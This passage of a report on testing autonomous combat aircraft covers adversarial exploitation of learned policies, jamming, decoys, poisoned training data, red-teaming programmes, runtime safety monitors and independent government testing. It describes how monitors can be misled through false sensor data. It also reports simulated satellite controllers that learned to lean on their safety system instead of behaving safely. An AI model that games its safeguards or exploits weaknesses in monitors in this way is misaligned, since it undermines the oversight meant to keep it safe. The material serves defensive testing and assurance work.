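The Go win rates don't apply to air combat. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo and play as many games as it needed, while an enemy normally has neither the CCA's software nor a simulator that matches it. A fighter pilot also has imperfect sensors, has to obey physics and may not survive a failed experiment, whereas a Go player sees the whole board and can set up the same position again.

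An enemy can still learn a CCA's habits by watching it. Suppose a CCA turns left 80% of the time when a missile approaches. An enemy who sees it turn ten times has about a 68% chance of seeing at least eight turns to the left. If the CCA chose left or right at random, the chance would be about 5%. Every aircraft with the same software has the same habit, so the enemy can pool sightings of different aircraft in a way that isn't possible with different human pilots.

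The CCA could turn left and right equally often to make its turns harder to predict, but if left is usually safer, it would take the more dangerous turn more often. Frequent software updates might also remove a habit before an enemy can exploit it, although KataGo's weakness persisted through years of further training.

An enemy who adapts on little evidence may also guess wrong. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker program that adjusts to its opponent during play. It improved its results against eight of twelve opponents, most of all against a very reckless one. Against one opponent who rarely folded, it lost substantially more than standard play would have, apparently because it bluffed too much.

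The damage an adversary can do depends heavily on how much it knows. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured this in a simplified poker game in which some of a player's available moves were removed. The player's average result was −0.98 when the removals were random, −1.71 when an adversary chose them using public information and −2.30 when the adversary also used private information. Many tests amount to random disruption, which in this game understated the damage even from an adversary that used only public information.

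A useful test of a CCA would give separate teams different amounts of information. One might get recordings of ten flights, and another a copy of the software and a simulator. If only the second team can beat the aircraft, keeping the software secret protects it, but that protection could disappear if the enemy recovers a crashed jet.

### Jamming, decoys and corrupted data

An enemy can also attack the information the software depends on. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, call for rigorous testing against altered inputs and poisoned training data. The software needs similar tests against jamming, false navigation signals and decoys.

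| Hostile condition | What testers vary | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming of radios or radar | Strength, duration, affected equipment and phase of flight | Tasks completed, behaviour after losing the link and time to recover |
| False navigation signals | Size of the error and the other navigation sensors available | Distance between the real and believed positions, time to detection and false alarms |
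| Decoys | Number, realism and the mix with real aircraft | Decoys accepted, real aircraft rejected and missiles wasted |
| Altered images | Distance, angle, light and type of alteration | Errors compared with unaltered images, and their effect on the mission |
| Poisoned training data | Share and type of corrupted examples in a test copy of the data | Examples caught by the developer's checks and changes in the trained network's errors |

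Testers need to try several levels of jamming, because a test at a single level can rank two aircraft wrongly. Suppose one aircraft completes 95%, 85% and 70% of its tasks as the jamming gets stronger, and another completes 95%, 94% and 5%. The second looks better if they are tested only at the middle level, but an enemy with a slightly stronger jammer could make it fail at nearly all its tasks.

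When testing against false navigation signals, testers also have to count the genuine signals that the software rejects. An aircraft that rejects every satellite signal is hard to mislead, but it may get lost even when nobody is interfering with the signals.

The ratio of decoys to real aircraft matters as much as the quality of the decoys, and an enemy with cheap decoys can raise it. Suppose the software correctly accepts 95% of real aircraft and wrongly accepts 20% of decoys. With ten real aircraft and two decoys, about 4% of the targets it accepts are decoys. With ten real aircraft and 40 decoys, the figure is about 46%, although the software is no worse at recognising either kind.

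Deliberately altered images can mislead a classifier even when a person would barely notice the change. Testers should compare the results with those for randomly altered images, to see whether the classifier has a specific weakness or is sensitive to poor images in general. They also have to trace the effects of each error through the whole aircraft. A wrong label in one video frame may do no harm, but one that lasts ten seconds could lead a pilot to approve an attack.

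Specialised test teams can miss the connection between misleading inputs and physical danger. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without anyone testing whether a misleading image could make it move dangerously.

Poisoned training data is hard to find by sampling. If 50 images out of 100,000 are corrupt, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has about a 60% chance of missing them all. Records of where each image came from and who changed it are therefore important evidence. Flight tests alone are a weak check, because a corrupted network may behave normally in every condition the testers fly.

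### Military red teams

DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for military systems that use AI. Earlier researchers mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the security risks of these systems in the field "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025).

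SABER covers air and ground systems that the military could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. The plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The exercises should establish baseline measurements for attackers and defenders, and the red team will improve its methods in repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles.

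Two features of the design are particularly good. The red team gets different amounts of information about the system, so DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps. The team must also consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, while the drone has colour and thermal cameras. An attack that works on one camera may fail if another sensor's data contradicts it.

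The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is also concerned about an enemy who combines several kinds of attack, according to DARPA. For example, a jet that loses satellite navigation may rely more on its cameras, which makes misleading images more dangerous. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this added danger.

These documents describe SABER's plans and give no attack success rates, so they are not yet evidence that any aircraft can resist attack. The most concrete public evidence is the mixed record of Anduril's Ghost and Shield AI's V-BAT under jamming in Ukraine. Both aircraft are much simpler than a CCA, but Ghost, at least, faced a real enemy that had strong reason to improve its jammers.

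### Secret threats and the limits of a test team

The best data on enemy jammers, missiles and decoys are usually classified. Engineers without access have to guess, and a CCA that resists the jammer they imagined may fail against the real one. Testers with access can use better models but may not be able to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. Even perfect intelligence describes only what the enemy has now, and the enemy may design something new after seeing the CCA.

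A test team may also be less inventive than an enemy air force with more people and several years to work on the problem. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their trained adversaries did. Automated search can therefore find some weaknesses that people miss. But once an adversary has found one trick that works, its training gives it little incentive to find another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training a new opponent.

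Defenders of red teams reply that a team can help without finding every weakness. Repeated rounds tend to find the easiest failures first, and an enemy is most likely to find those too. Suppose a CCA has three weaknesses, and a team has a 50%, 10% and 1% chance of finding each one in any week. If nobody tests the aircraft, an equally skilled enemy who searches for ten weeks is almost certain to find at least one. If a red team searches for ten weeks first and engineers fix whatever it finds, the enemy's chance falls to about 30%. But if the enemy then searches for 100 weeks, the chance rises to about 72%.

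The calculation assumes that every fix works and that the red team and the enemy search for weaknesses independently. KataGo's repairs show that the first assumption can be badly wrong. Red-teaming protects better than the calculation suggests if the red team and the enemy tend to think of the same ideas, and less well if they tend to think of different ones.

The Go experiments partly support the reply. Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), and training the much more effective ring adversary took about 2,200. After nine rounds of attack and repair, a new adversary trained for about 1,400 GPU-days won 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, but 81% when KataGo used 512. It also learned to beat the repaired program at low search levels faster than the original ring adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired one. The repairs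 increased the computing needed for a successful attack only when KataGo had time to search, and a CCA in a close fight may have very little time to search.

A red team's report should state how long the team searched, what it knew about the aircraft and how much effort each successive failure took to find. Finding no weakness after two weeks with a few flight recordings is much weaker evidence than finding none after a year with a copy of the software.

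## Safety limits that can be proved or enforced in flight

Testers can't fly enough hours to rule out rare failures, and an enemy may find a weakness they missed. Engineers can prevent some of the worst results with runtime assurance, in which a much simpler program overrides the complex software when it is about to break a safety limit. It suits limits on things the aircraft can measure, such as its height, but is of little help with tactics.

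### One cycle of runtime assurance

A basic runtime assurance system has four parts. The primary controller does the main job and can be a neural network or a human pilot. A monitor checks each of its commands. A backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft.

Suppose the system runs 50 times a second and a learned policy commands a steeper dive. The monitor uses the aircraft's measured height, speed and attitude to calculate what would happen if the aircraft followed that command for one more cycle and then started the backup manoeuvre. If the aircraft would stay above the minimum height, the switch passes the command on; otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

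The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be within its limits but already certain to break them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres it obeys the rule, but it may be closing too fast for any turn or climb to prevent a collision.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch thoroughly, but they don't have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the policy. This is a big advantage for a programme that plans frequent updates. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The monitor would not be triggered by an aircraft that circles at a safe height without carrying out its mission.

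### The barrier condition and an altitude floor

Engineers can write a safety limit as a margin h, a number calculated from the aircraft's state. The margin must stay at or above zero, and it may shrink only at a rate bounded by its current size:

h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If α is 0.1 per second and the margin is 500 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 50 metres per second. At 100 metres it may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and at zero it must not shrink. A margin that obeys this rule can approach zero but never become negative.

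Height above the floor is a poor choice of margin, because an aircraft can't stop descending instantly. Suppose a CCA is descending at v = 150 m/s. It takes τ = 0.5 seconds to respond, and then has a net upward acceleration of a = 40 m/s², about what a 5 g pull provides after subtracting gravity. The height it needs to level out is

vτ + v²/(2a) = 75 + 281 = 356 metres

If the floor is at 1,000 metres, the monitor must therefore act before the aircraft drops below 1,356 metres. A better margin subtracts this stopping distance from the height above the floor:

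h = height − floor − vτ − v²/(2a)

The stopping distance grows quickly with speed, and at 300 m/s it is 1,275 metres. It also depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. An aircraft that can accelerate at only 30 m/s², perhaps because it is heavier than the designers assumed, needs 450 metres. If it started its recovery with 356 metres left, it would go 94 metres below the floor.

The limit on how fast h may shrink makes the recovery more gradual. In a steady dive at 150 m/s, h falls by 150 metres every second. If α is 0.5 per second, the rule allows this rate only while h is at least 300 metres, so the system starts to ease the dive 656 metres above the floor. A larger α lets the aircraft dive for longer and then recover more sharply.

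A simple switch lets the primary controller fly the aircraft until the last moment, then gives full control to the backup. Near the limit it may alternate rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the actuators, so designers often make it hold the backup manoeuvre until the aircraft is safely clear. A more sophisticated system calculates the safe command closest to the primary controller's. This interferes less but needs more computing and a model of how each command will affect the safety margin.

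### Limits flown on the X-62A

A year after the X-62A's dogfights, researchers used the same aircraft to test a system called Guardrails, which blends the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the formula

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how close to the limit the system starts to intervene. The backup command has 5% of the control when βh is 3, 37% when it is 1 and all of it when the margin reaches zero. To find the margin, the software simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest margin at any point along the way.

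The team flew 14 test points on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a geofence (a boundary on the map) and a maximum load of 4 g. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break a combination of limits for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and the height limits throughout.

The aircraft exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept the commands within the limits, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model, which treats it as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path. A mathematical guarantee covers only the modelled aircraft, so it did not rule out these overshoots. They were harmless, and the researchers could remove them by commanding a slightly lower limit.

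Other imperfections were that Guardrails intervened quite far above the floor and that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards it. Some tests caused rapid losses of speed, which none of the limits covered. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so he has an interest in the result, but the published recordings include the overshoots and the bobbing.

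The tests are strong evidence that software can enforce simple limits on a real fighter even when a pilot is determined to break them. None of the tests used a learned policy. The proof applies to any primary controller, but a learned policy could spend much more time than a pilot in conditions where the simple model is wrong.

### The F-16's record

The best evidence from everyday service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

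In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of the fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98% figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

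The designers gave preventing collisions only third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do that.

To find out when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery counts as nuisance-free if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have meant hitting the ground. Engineers then tested the idea in more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

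Public figures on unwanted recoveries are much poorer. A former member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a website for military pilots, that the squadron had three in 1,000 hours. He also mentioned one during strafing (diving to fire at a ground target), which he attributed to rising terrain. This count is one pilot's recollection, and a test squadron probably flies more aggressively than most.

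Even a rate that low could mean far more unwanted recoveries than saves. If a fleet flew 150,000 hours a year and the system saved one aircraft in that time, three unwanted recoveries per 1,000 hours would add up to 450 for that one save. The trade-off is hard to avoid because the most dangerous flying also looks most like an approaching crash. The system's first save came during a strafing attack, according to Air Force Magazine.

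### Taking learned controllers from simulation to hardware

Auto GCAS usually protects an aircraft from a pilot who has made a mistake or passed out. Designers can train a learned controller with the safety system running, but the controller may then learn to depend on that system. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when the Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme trained neural networks to control simulated satellites. Networks that were not penalised for interventions let the safety system take over in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely. Testers should therefore count interventions, and fly the controller in simulation with the safety system switched off.

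A later project took a controller based on this research into orbit. The network had to point a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps the project took.

| Step | Amount of testing | What it added |
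|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Thousands of runs | A search for situations in which the network fails |
| Flight processor connected to a simulator | Ten tests | Real timing and message formats |
| Attitude-control hardware added | Eight tests | The real control board and reaction wheels |
| Orbit | Flight test | The real satellite and its surroundings |

Each decision the network made affected what it observed next, which replayed recordings can't reproduce. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that there was an error in how the software calculated those commands.

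In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target when the Sun came too close, much as it had in the ground tests. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, so it tested the simulators' accuracy, not their ability to forecast the flight in advance. A separate statistical model, the "watchdog", monitors activity inside the network and estimates the network's performance. Its estimate was falling about six minutes before the sensor strayed more than 30 degrees from its target, which is promising but only one event. The team has not yet published how its runtime safety limits performed.

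The same sequence should work for a CCA, but an aircraft is harder to simulate than the satellite was, because it can stall, fly through turbulence and come under attack.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers one input at a time. For example, if a unit in a neural network outputs max(0, 2p − q), where p and q are sensor readings between 0 and 1, an engineer can prove without trying any values that the output is never above 2, because 2p is at most 2 and q is at least 0. A verification program applies the same reasoning to a whole network, layer by layer.

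These ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers. If two units always produce the same value between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always zero, but the ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. The program can narrow the ranges by considering separately the cases where each unit is on or off. Control networks trained by reinforcement learning typically have two to six layers of 32 to 512 units, according to Hobbs and colleagues' account of the satellite test. Even the smallest of these has 64 units and up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, on–off combinations. Verification programs can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but the work still tends to grow quickly with the size of the network.

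Proving that an aircraft is safe also requires a model of how it moves, because each output changes the next input. In STARS, researchers working with Stanford proved that a network would eventually dock a simulated spacecraft, moving in two dimensions, from anywhere in a defined region, and would never dock it above a safe speed. Hobbs and colleagues call this result state of the art, but say such proofs work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion.

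Four numbers describe the docking spacecraft's motion, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing the range of each into 100 steps gives 100 million regions to check. The simplified X-62A model has eight numbers, which gives 10¹⁶ regions, and adding an identical opponent gives 10³². Practical methods are more efficient than a uniform grid, but the work they require grows in the same way. They also can't correct a bad model. If the equations leave out the stall, a mathematically valid proof that the aircraft always recovers may be wrong about the real aircraft.

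Proving properties of the monitor is usually more practical than proving properties of the network it supervises. A switch that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the wheels are down, the aircraft is refuelling or the altimeter is working, has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a program can check them all. Someone still has to state precisely what the switch should do in each case.

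### Assurance cases

No single proof or test covers a whole aircraft, so engineers combine several in an assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The Department of Defense recommends listing "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false, and answering them. A short assurance case for the altitude floor could look like this.

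| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On training flights over the test range, the CCA will not descend below 1,000 metres |
| Argument | Whatever the mission autonomy commands, the monitor starts a recovery while the aircraft has enough height left to level out |
| Evidence | A proof that the formula is right for the aircraft model; flight measurements of delay and upward acceleration; tests with a failed altimeter |
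| Defeater | With full fuel and missiles, the aircraft may pull up more slowly than it did in the tests |
| Answer | Repeat the measurements at the heaviest permitted weight and use the lowest acceleration |

Laying out the argument makes it easier to see what an update affects and where the case is weak. Retraining the mission autonomy doesn't affect this case, but adding a new missile that makes the aircraft heavier does. If the claim depends on four independent conditions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the claim has only about an 81% chance of being true. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the department acknowledges that judging overall confidence is difficult. Even a well-organised case can be wrong if its writers missed a defeater, so someone outside the development team should look for more.

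### What a monitor can't check

Collision, altitude and geofence limits are conditions on distances and speeds, but even these depend on assumptions. A collision monitor has to predict what the other aircraft will do. If it assumes that a wingman might at any moment turn towards its aircraft as hard as possible, it will forbid close formation flying.

Correct identification of a target is much harder to write as a condition. Engineers can require two sensors to agree before the aircraft offers a target to its operator, and a monitor can enforce that rule perfectly, but a good decoy may fool both sensors. Engineers can also prove that an image network's label won't change if every pixel changes by less than a certain amount, but the original label may be wrong. Sound tactics are even harder to write as a condition, because a turn that works well against one opponent can get the aircraft shot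 down by another.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the altimeter reads 100 metres too high, the recovery starts 100 metres too low. False satellite navigation signals can cause the aircraft to cross a geofence while the monitor still calculates that it is inside. Sharing sensors between the monitor and the mission autonomy increases the risk, because one false signal can cause errors in both.

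Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it relies on and won't start a recovery if a supporting system has failed. Otherwise, Hobbs and colleagues explain in their 2021 tutorial, a faulty navigation system might make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The rule makes sense for a crewed fighter, whose pilot can look outside. A CCA has no pilot aboard, so if it turned off its monitor whenever an enemy jammed its navigation, it would lose the protection when it was most likely to need it.

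The backup manoeuvre also needs working flight autonomy. A faulty autopilot caused the YFQ-42A crash, and a monitor that ordered that autopilot to climb would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### Needless interventions in combat

An unnecessary recovery wastes a few seconds in training. In combat, an aircraft may dive towards the ground to escape a missile, and a monitor that pulls it up too early could get it shot down.

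Suppose that in 1,000 such dives, the monitor prevents one crash but intervenes needlessly 20 times. If each needless recovery raises the chance of being shot down by ten percentage points, the monitor causes an average of two losses to save one aircraft. With five needless recoveries, the average would fall to half an aircraft, and the monitor would be worth having. In training, where nobody is firing missiles at the aircraft, it would be worth having in either case.

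The F-16's designers dealt with this by letting pilots choose between a normal mode with comfortable safety buffers and a minimum mode that allows lower flying with less protection. Pilots can also turn the system off. The prototype control screen from STARS goes further by letting a satellite operator rank the limits, change their values or disable them one by one.

A CCA has nobody aboard to make that choice, and the fighter pilot directing it may be too busy or out of contact. The Air Force could set the limits before take-off, or let the mission autonomy relax some of them when a missile approaches. If the mission autonomy can relax them, a false missile warning could remove the protection, and the autonomy would control how strict the monitor meant to restrain it is. A fixed rule that lowers the altitude floor but never removes it would be easier to verify.

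## Independent government testing: rules, access and staff

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar because he believed the battery was targeting him.

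The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The board considered the Patriot a success against Iraq's ballistic missiles, nine of which it engaged. But engineers had designed the system to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. In Iraq, missiles were rare, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

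A change like that can turn a tolerable error rate into a serious one. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. At that rate, a test with 200 friendly flights would have a 99% chance of showing no error, while a war with 41,000 flights would have an 87% chance of at least one. The Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly a fifth of its targets were friendly. If it had engaged 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of its targets.

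A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found a related problem. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter.

Other faults had shown up before the war. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and it did so again in the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Test results protect people only if someone is required to act on them, and both the developer and the service that wants the weapon have reasons to delay.

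### What makes a test independent

A test's independence depends on who pays the testers, picks the scenarios, holds the data and may publish the results. A company that picks its own scenarios can leave out the hard ones and still report the others honestly. A tester who gets recordings only from the company can't look for events that the recordings omit. If a tester needs the programme's permission to publish, people outside the programme may never learn of a serious fault.

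| | Contractor testing | Government developmental testing | Operational testing under Pentagon oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, often out of a government contract | The service that is buying the weapon | The service, while a separate Pentagon office reviews the work |
| Who picks the scenarios? | The company | The programme office and government testers, usually with the company | The service's operational test agency, with the Pentagon office's approval |
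| Who holds the data? | The company | The government and the company | The government |
| Who may publish? | The company, within security rules | The service | The Pentagon office, which has to report to Congress |

Congress created a separate office under the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 because it was concerned that the Pentagon lacked a clear and independent view of how its weapons performed in real-world conditions, according to CBS News. A major weapon needs operational testing before full-rate production, though the law lets a service buy an early batch first.

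DOT&E's verdicts are often unfavourable. From 2016 to 2024 it judged 89 of 167 systems, or 53%, to be operationally effective, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In the 2025 fiscal year it judged four of 11 effective, but that sample is too small to show a decline. Some of the others were partly effective. Still, most of these systems had been through years of contractor and developmental testing, so good results in those tests alone do not justify confidence that a new weapon will pass an independent one.

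Most of the public evidence about the CCA comes from contractor and developmental testing. Bennet (2026) reported in *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone* that government testers led the missile launch in July 2026. But the testers belong to the 412th Test Wing, which is part of the service buying the aircraft.

Independent testers know less about a system than its builders do, so they need good access to the developer's data and software. Rules and contracts partly determine how much access they get.

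### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule for these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023. In September 2025, it still listed the directive among the policies for testing autonomous systems.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The YFQ-44A was probably semi-autonomous in its July launch, because an operator ordered it to engage a particular target.

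Both kinds need realistic developmental and operational testing. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. The design must also make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

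Most autonomous weapons also need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode designed for autonomous operation. An update that gave the CCA a mode for choosing its own targets could therefore end its exemption, even if nobody planned to use that mode.

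The directive sets no pass marks, so two testers could both follow it and disagree about whether a weapon is ready. Its rules for software updates also suit hand-written code better than neural networks. After an update, testers must rerun safety checks and identify any new operating states and any changes in how the system moves between them. This is fairly easy for a program with modes called "patrol", "intercept" and "return". A learned policy may have no such list of modes, and retraining can change when it turns towards an opponent without adding anything an engineer would call a state.

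### The data that developers don't see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems and divides the data for a learned component into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
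| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes, so that developers and testers measure the same thing |
| Independent test | Estimating how it will perform in operations | No |

The independent test dataset must not share any examples with the other three. It has to represent real operations, allow for false or erroneous inputs and include some examples unlike those in training. Testers choose and reserve it with a "trusted agent" that the programme appoints, and they should enlarge it over time.

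The rule against shared examples still allows near-duplicates, such as two images taken a moment apart on the same flight. The manual suggests that testers measure how similar the test data is to the training data, which would partly address this, but a better rule would prevent data from the same flight from appearing in both sets.

Showing the developer the images its network got wrong also uses up the dataset. Suppose testers have 1,000 withheld images and the network gets 80 wrong. Its engineers will want to see those 80 to fix the problem. Once they have, a better score on the same images may only mean that the network has learned those cases. The testers can release some of the failures, but they then need to replace those images.

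Testers are also supposed to get the training data and the model's technical specifications. The Department of Defense wants them to help write the contracts so that they can obtain the trained parameters, the training settings and access to the developer's computing environment. These terms are much easier to get while companies are still competing, because once a contract is signed the developer has less reason to agree and can charge more. For the CCA, this matters for the several years in which the Air Force can buy software licences from its pool of six companies.

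Survivability tests must cover poisoned training data and attempts to deceive the model. After the weapon enters service, testers must help detect drift, a shift in the data the system encounters away from the data it was trained on. They also support automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. The programme manager must decide beforehand what will trigger new tests. For example, a programme might retest an aircraft's image network if more than 5% of the objects it encounters in a month look unlike anything in its training data.

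However, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning", generative AI or other advanced types. The department intends to add them when methods for testing them mature. This is a large gap for air combat, since the learned policies that flew the X-62A were trained with reinforcement learning. The manual would probably cover a CCA's image recogniser, but it would not cover a learned tactical policy in the same aircraft. The general rules for operational testing would still require the whole aircraft to be tested, but testers would have no detailed procedure for the learned policy, which is the hardest part to inspect.

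These rules may change. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it and its partners would overhaul their policies, guidance and manuals to use more data from contractors and other stages of testing. Using this data could fill the gap for reinforcement learning or weaken the separation between the developer's data and the tester's.

### A withheld test for software that acts

Testers can withhold test images from an image network. A learned policy's decisions change its later inputs, so testers have to withhold the starting situations and opponents for its test fights instead.

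A company could deliver a fixed version of its software, which government testers would run on their own computers in a simulator that the company had not used for training. The testers would choose starting positions, weather, data link failures and restrictions on firing. The opponents would come from another company or a government laboratory, and some would be human pilots. The A-GRA makes this more practical because testers can connect each company's software through the same interface.

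New starting positions alone are not enough. Suppose a policy wins the following shares of its fights.

| | Scenarios like those in training | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents from training | 88% | 84% |
| New opponents | 61% | 57% |

In this invented example, new scenarios lower the win rate by four percentage points and new opponents lower it by 27. If the testers had changed only the scenarios, they would have reported an 84% win rate and concluded that the policy coped well with unfamiliar conditions.

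The number of opponents also limits how precise the result can be. If a policy's win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of s, and testers use K of them, the typical error in the average win rate is at least about

s / √K

If s is 20 percentage points, the error is about nine points with five opponents and between four and five with 20. Flying 10,000 fights against the same five opponents won't reduce the error below about nine points, because the uncertainty is about how the policy would do against other opponents. Testers with a limited budget should usually add opponents before adding fights.

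Testers can use the withheld fights to estimate how well the policy performs against a range of unfamiliar opponents. To look for the worst case, they still need to train an adversary against the finished policy.

In real flight, testers can't keep everything secret, because safety pilots, range controllers and the company's engineers have to know the height limits, the number of aircraft and what to do in an emergency. Testers could still withhold when the opponent will turn or when the data link will fail. But they would have to check every permitted combination for safety beforehand, which takes longer than approving one planned manoeuvre.

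### What testers find difficult

The September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing lists 13 challenges. Three concern what to test: writing requirements, covering enough conditions, and keeping up as missions change. Four concern the technology: data, black-box components, software that continues to learn, and integration with other systems. Three concern people: ethics, teamwork between humans and autonomy, and a shortage of suitable staff. The other three are safety, exploitable vulnerabilities, and the infrastructure for testing.

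Even a well-run test can reveal little if the requirements are poor. The Department of Defense warns that descriptions of the intended behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. "Support the crewed fighter effectively" is too broad, because a company and a tester can watch the same flight and disagree about whether the aircraft did it. "Turn within two seconds of an order" is testable but too narrow, because an aircraft could meet it by turning in the wrong direction. A useful requirement specifies the result, the conditions and an acceptable failure rate, and operators need to agree on it before the tests begin.

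Autonomy also moves responsibility for safety away from the user and towards the designer, the developer and the tester. A fighter pilot who finds that a crewed jet handles badly near the ground can fly it more carefully, but a CCA's supervisor may have no chance to compensate. Testing is therefore one of the few remaining chances to catch such a problem, so a CCA's testers have good reason to ask for more evidence than they would for a crewed aircraft.

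The guidebook is advisory, so a programme can ignore any of it. *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is more binding. It requires major parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Teams assess the risks of each project, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. This makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but those people all work for the ministry that wants the system. Britain has no close counterpart to DOT&E, which is legally required to report test results to Congress.

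### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support. By September the number of posts had risen to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

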